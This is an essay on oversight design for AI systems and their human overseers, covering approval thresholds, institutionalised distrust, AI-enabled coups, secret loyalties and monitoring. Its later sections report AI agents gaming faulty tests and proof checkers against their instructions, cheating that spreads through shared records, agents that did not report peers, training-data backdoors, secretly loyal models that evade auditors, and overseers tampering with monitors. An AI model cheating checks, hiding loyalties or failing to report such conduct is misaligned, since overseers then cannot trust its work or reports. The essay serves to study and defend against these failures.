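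A majority vote avoids much of the blocking. If any two of three independent approvers can authorise an action, there are enough corrupt approvers to pass a harmful one in about 0.03% of cases, or 0.12% if a tenth of the risk is shared. A good action is blocked only when two approvers wrongly object, which happens about 0.7% of the time. Both rates are much lower than with a single approver.

The AI Act has a two-person rule for certain systems that recognise people at a distance, for example by their faces. Under Article 14, at least two people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. Laux noted that the 2021 draft gave no reason for choosing two. He argued that two people can guard against corruption, but that the law should add a third to improve the quality of the judgement. The final Act allows exceptions for police and border authorities where the requirement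 is disproportionate under national or EU law. These exceptions weaken the rule where a corrupt official could do some of the worst harm.

### Building distrust into oversight

More broadly, Laux proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated. He calls this institutionalised distrust and takes the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who thought democracies earn trust because they build distrust into their institutions. For example, a jury has twelve members partly because one juror might be corrupt. Like Hume's maxim about knaves, the approach doesn't require believing that most overseers are bad.

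Laux sets out six principles. Institutions should justify how they use and oversee AI, limit how long auditors serve, make important decisions collectively, limit the powers of each oversight body, let people challenge decisions, and publish how oversight works and how well. He wrote mainly about public bodies, but several familiar safeguards that fit these principles would also suit an AI company.

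Separation of duties means splitting a task so that nobody can complete it alone. The engineer who writes an AI system's instructions should not also approve its actions and keep the records of what it did. Laux worries that oversight bodies will try to expand their powers as they become more expert, since others will tend to defer to them. He suggests having several bodies with similar technical skill, so that one can challenge another.

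Rotation makes it harder for people to build corrupt relationships. An auditor who hopes an AI company will hire him again has a reason to go easy on it, so Laux would make companies change auditors from time to time. Rotation can also work within a team. If 20 officers work in randomly chosen pairs, an officer with one accomplice has only about a 5% chance of being paired with him on a given shift. But over 50 shifts, they have about a 93% chance of working together at least once, so random pairing is weak protection if the conspirators can wait.

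Logs help only if the overseer can't edit them and someone outside his chain of command reads them. They can deter a person who fears punishment and help a court undo what he did, but they do little against a leader who can dismiss the court.

A limited term ends an overseer's power without anyone having to prove misconduct, which helps if power changes people slowly. But it works only if someone can make the overseer leave, and near the end of the term the overseer loses the incentive to behave well in order to be reappointed, as the Brazilian mayors did.

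Granting power in steps limits the harm a mistake can do. A new overseer might begin by approving actions that colleagues can reverse within a day, and move to more serious ones after a year of audits. Someone should still be able to stop the overseer after the last step, because a person who wants power can behave well until they have it.

### The cost of too many checks

Every added check gives someone another chance to say no. If overseers can be sued or dismissed for approving something harmful, but suffer nothing for refusing something useful, they will refuse too often. Laux considers making overseers liable for negligence, and an agency that did so would need to watch for excessive refusals. He accepts that his principles conflict. For instance, rotating auditors may replace people who understand an AI system with people who don't.

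Distrust can also drive away the people an organisation most wants. A conscientious engineer may leave a job if she needs two signatures to fix a mistake, while someone who wants to misuse the job will put up with the requirement. The research on crowding out suggests that controls can also weaken the motives of those who stay.

Extra checks would have to drive away a very large share of honest candidates to outweigh the benefit of a second approver, though. Suppose 1% of candidates are corrupt, and the checks drive away half the honest ones and none of the corrupt ones. The share who are corrupt rises to about 2%. Two approvers from the remaining group would both be corrupt in about 0.04% of cases if their risks were independent, or 0.23% if a tenth of the risk were shared. Both figures are well below the 1% risk from a single approver chosen from the original group.

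The more serious objection is paralysis, because delaying some decisions can kill people. The answer is to require more checks the harder an action is to reverse. One official could approve routine decisions, with a sample audited later. It often makes sense to let any one overseer pause a dangerous AI system but require two to restart it or give it new powers. That rule would not suit a system that keeps patients alive or a power grid running, because one corrupt or frightened overseer could do great harm by pausing it.

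### When nobody else has to agree

Formal safeguards have always had an informal backup, because anyone who wanted to seize a country needed other people's help. Soldiers had to occupy buildings, officials to keep collecting taxes, and engineers to keep the electricity running. Any of them could refuse, leak the plan or work slowly. A dictator still depends on such people after taking power.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this safeguard. A leader no longer needs to persuade soldiers and officials if AI systems can do their work. The paper describes three sources of danger. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that other people trust. Or a small group could get sole access to AI that is extremely good at planning, persuasion,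 hacking or weapons design.

AI could make a coup much easier without replacing everyone involved. A plot that needs 1,000 willing people will probably include someone who reveals it. If AI cuts the number to ten, the leader can choose his ten most devoted followers.

In a human army, thousands of people can refuse an order. If the human in the loop is one official who approves the actions of an AI army that always obeys, only he can refuse. His approval may look like a safeguard against the AI, but it also gives him more power than any general has had.

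The argument depends on AI that can act reliably in the physical world and control a hostile population, which is much harder than writing code. A leader who relied on such AI would also be taking a risk, since he would have few people left to help him if it acted against him. But the danger could grow gradually, as each ministry replaces staff with AI for ordinary reasons such as cost.

When a model is openly loyal to someone, other people can at least object. A secretly loyal model advances one actor's interests without disclosing this to its users, operators or auditors, according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper. That actor could be a foreign state or an executive at the company that built the model. The paper reports that people can already train simple versions of these loyalties into models with downloadable weights, and that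 these versions evade auditors who can only ask the model questions. It also mentions a widely used model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

An insider might not need much access. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, in models of very different sizes. A loyalty that works without a trigger is harder to create, because the model has to recognise for itself when it can help its master and when it should hide. Banerjee and Aarne thought current models lacked the awareness, intelligence and independence to do this. Their view on awareness already looks doubtful, because Claude Mythos 5.2 often considered that it might be in a test.

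Banerjee and Aarne recommend strict access controls and tamper-proof logs at AI companies, records of where training data came from, audits of finished models, and monitoring of models in use. They consider all these defences badly underdeveloped. Audits work much better when auditors have full access. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Only teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded.

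Somebody then has to audit on the public's behalf. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that every US body now able to do this belongs to the executive branch. These bodies have good reason to look for loyalty to China or to an AI company, but much less to look for loyalty to the president. An administration can also influence AI companies through contracts, export licences and competition law, so a company might shape a model to please the administration without being asked. The think tank wants Congress to create its own evaluator, perhaps within its audit office, the GAO. Members of Congress have ambitions too, but an evaluator that answers to them is less likely to share the executive's reasons for ignoring a model's loyalty to the president. This makes it more useful than a second evaluator in the executive branch, for the same reason that two approvers should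 have little in common.

### Can AI check the overseers?

AI could also strengthen the checks on people. A monitoring system can read every log, including those human auditors would never get to, and it has no family to threaten and no use for a bribe. AI workers could also replace the safeguard that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear losing, if developers trained them to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. For example, if a general replaced his soldiers with AI trained this way and then attempted a coup, all of them would refuse to help.

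The weakness is that AI systems may also fail together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision, to study how cheating spreads among them. The agents had to write programs, but one of the tests was faulty and rejected correct code. They could report the fault, submit honest code that failed, or cheat, against their instructions, by writing code that passed the faulty test.

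In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. When agents could see a record of their teammates' work, 94% of those who saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, and 2% of the others did.

Vaid also tested an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But this did not stop other agents from learning to cheat. Of the 172 agents who saw the cheat in the record, 59 still cheated, although the record nearly always marked it as rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. A warning was much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated despite it.

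Models differed a great deal in how often they copied an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times. Other research has found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so neither company's models are consistently more honest. An organisation that wants AI monitors to check one another should use models from different developers, just as it would choose human approvers from different backgrounds. Vaid studied programming tasks with a faulty test, and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Nobody knows whether monitors would copy one another in the same way when a human overseer was abusing their position.

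A larger incident at Google DeepMind showed that honest agents may be unable to stop others from cheating. In 2026 its researchers told 100 agents to prove mathematical theorems without cheating, but 14% cheated anyway, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. One agent found that it could make a theorem trivially true by changing the meaning of its symbols. The platform put every accepted proof into a shared library, where other agents found the trick. In one run the group "solved" its last 34 problems in 27 minutes, tbreak reports. About 24% of the agents objected by auditing the fake proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

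AI agents don't always object when other agents cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which OpenAI agents used tricks that other agents had suggested on a message board. It found no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the others, perhaps because only agents already looking for ways to cheat were likely to find the board.

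An AI monitor that can only complain is as weak as DeepMind's whistleblowers, but one that can veto human decisions holds power itself, and nobody can yet show that its motives are safe enough for that. A middle course is to let the monitor delay an irreversible action and alert people in several institutions, who then decide whether to allow it. A false alarm would waste some time, and a corrupt official would have to win over more than one of those people.

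A corrupt overseer might instead try to alter the monitor. Suppose an overseer has a 1% chance of being corrupt and the monitor misses 10% of abuses. If he can't alter the monitor, the risk of an undetected abuse is 0.1%. If there is a 20% chance that he can alter it so that it misses all his abuses, the risk rises to 0.28%. Improving the monitor to miss 1% of abuses would then reduce the risk only to about 0.21%, whereas preventing him from altering it would reduce the risk to 0.1%.
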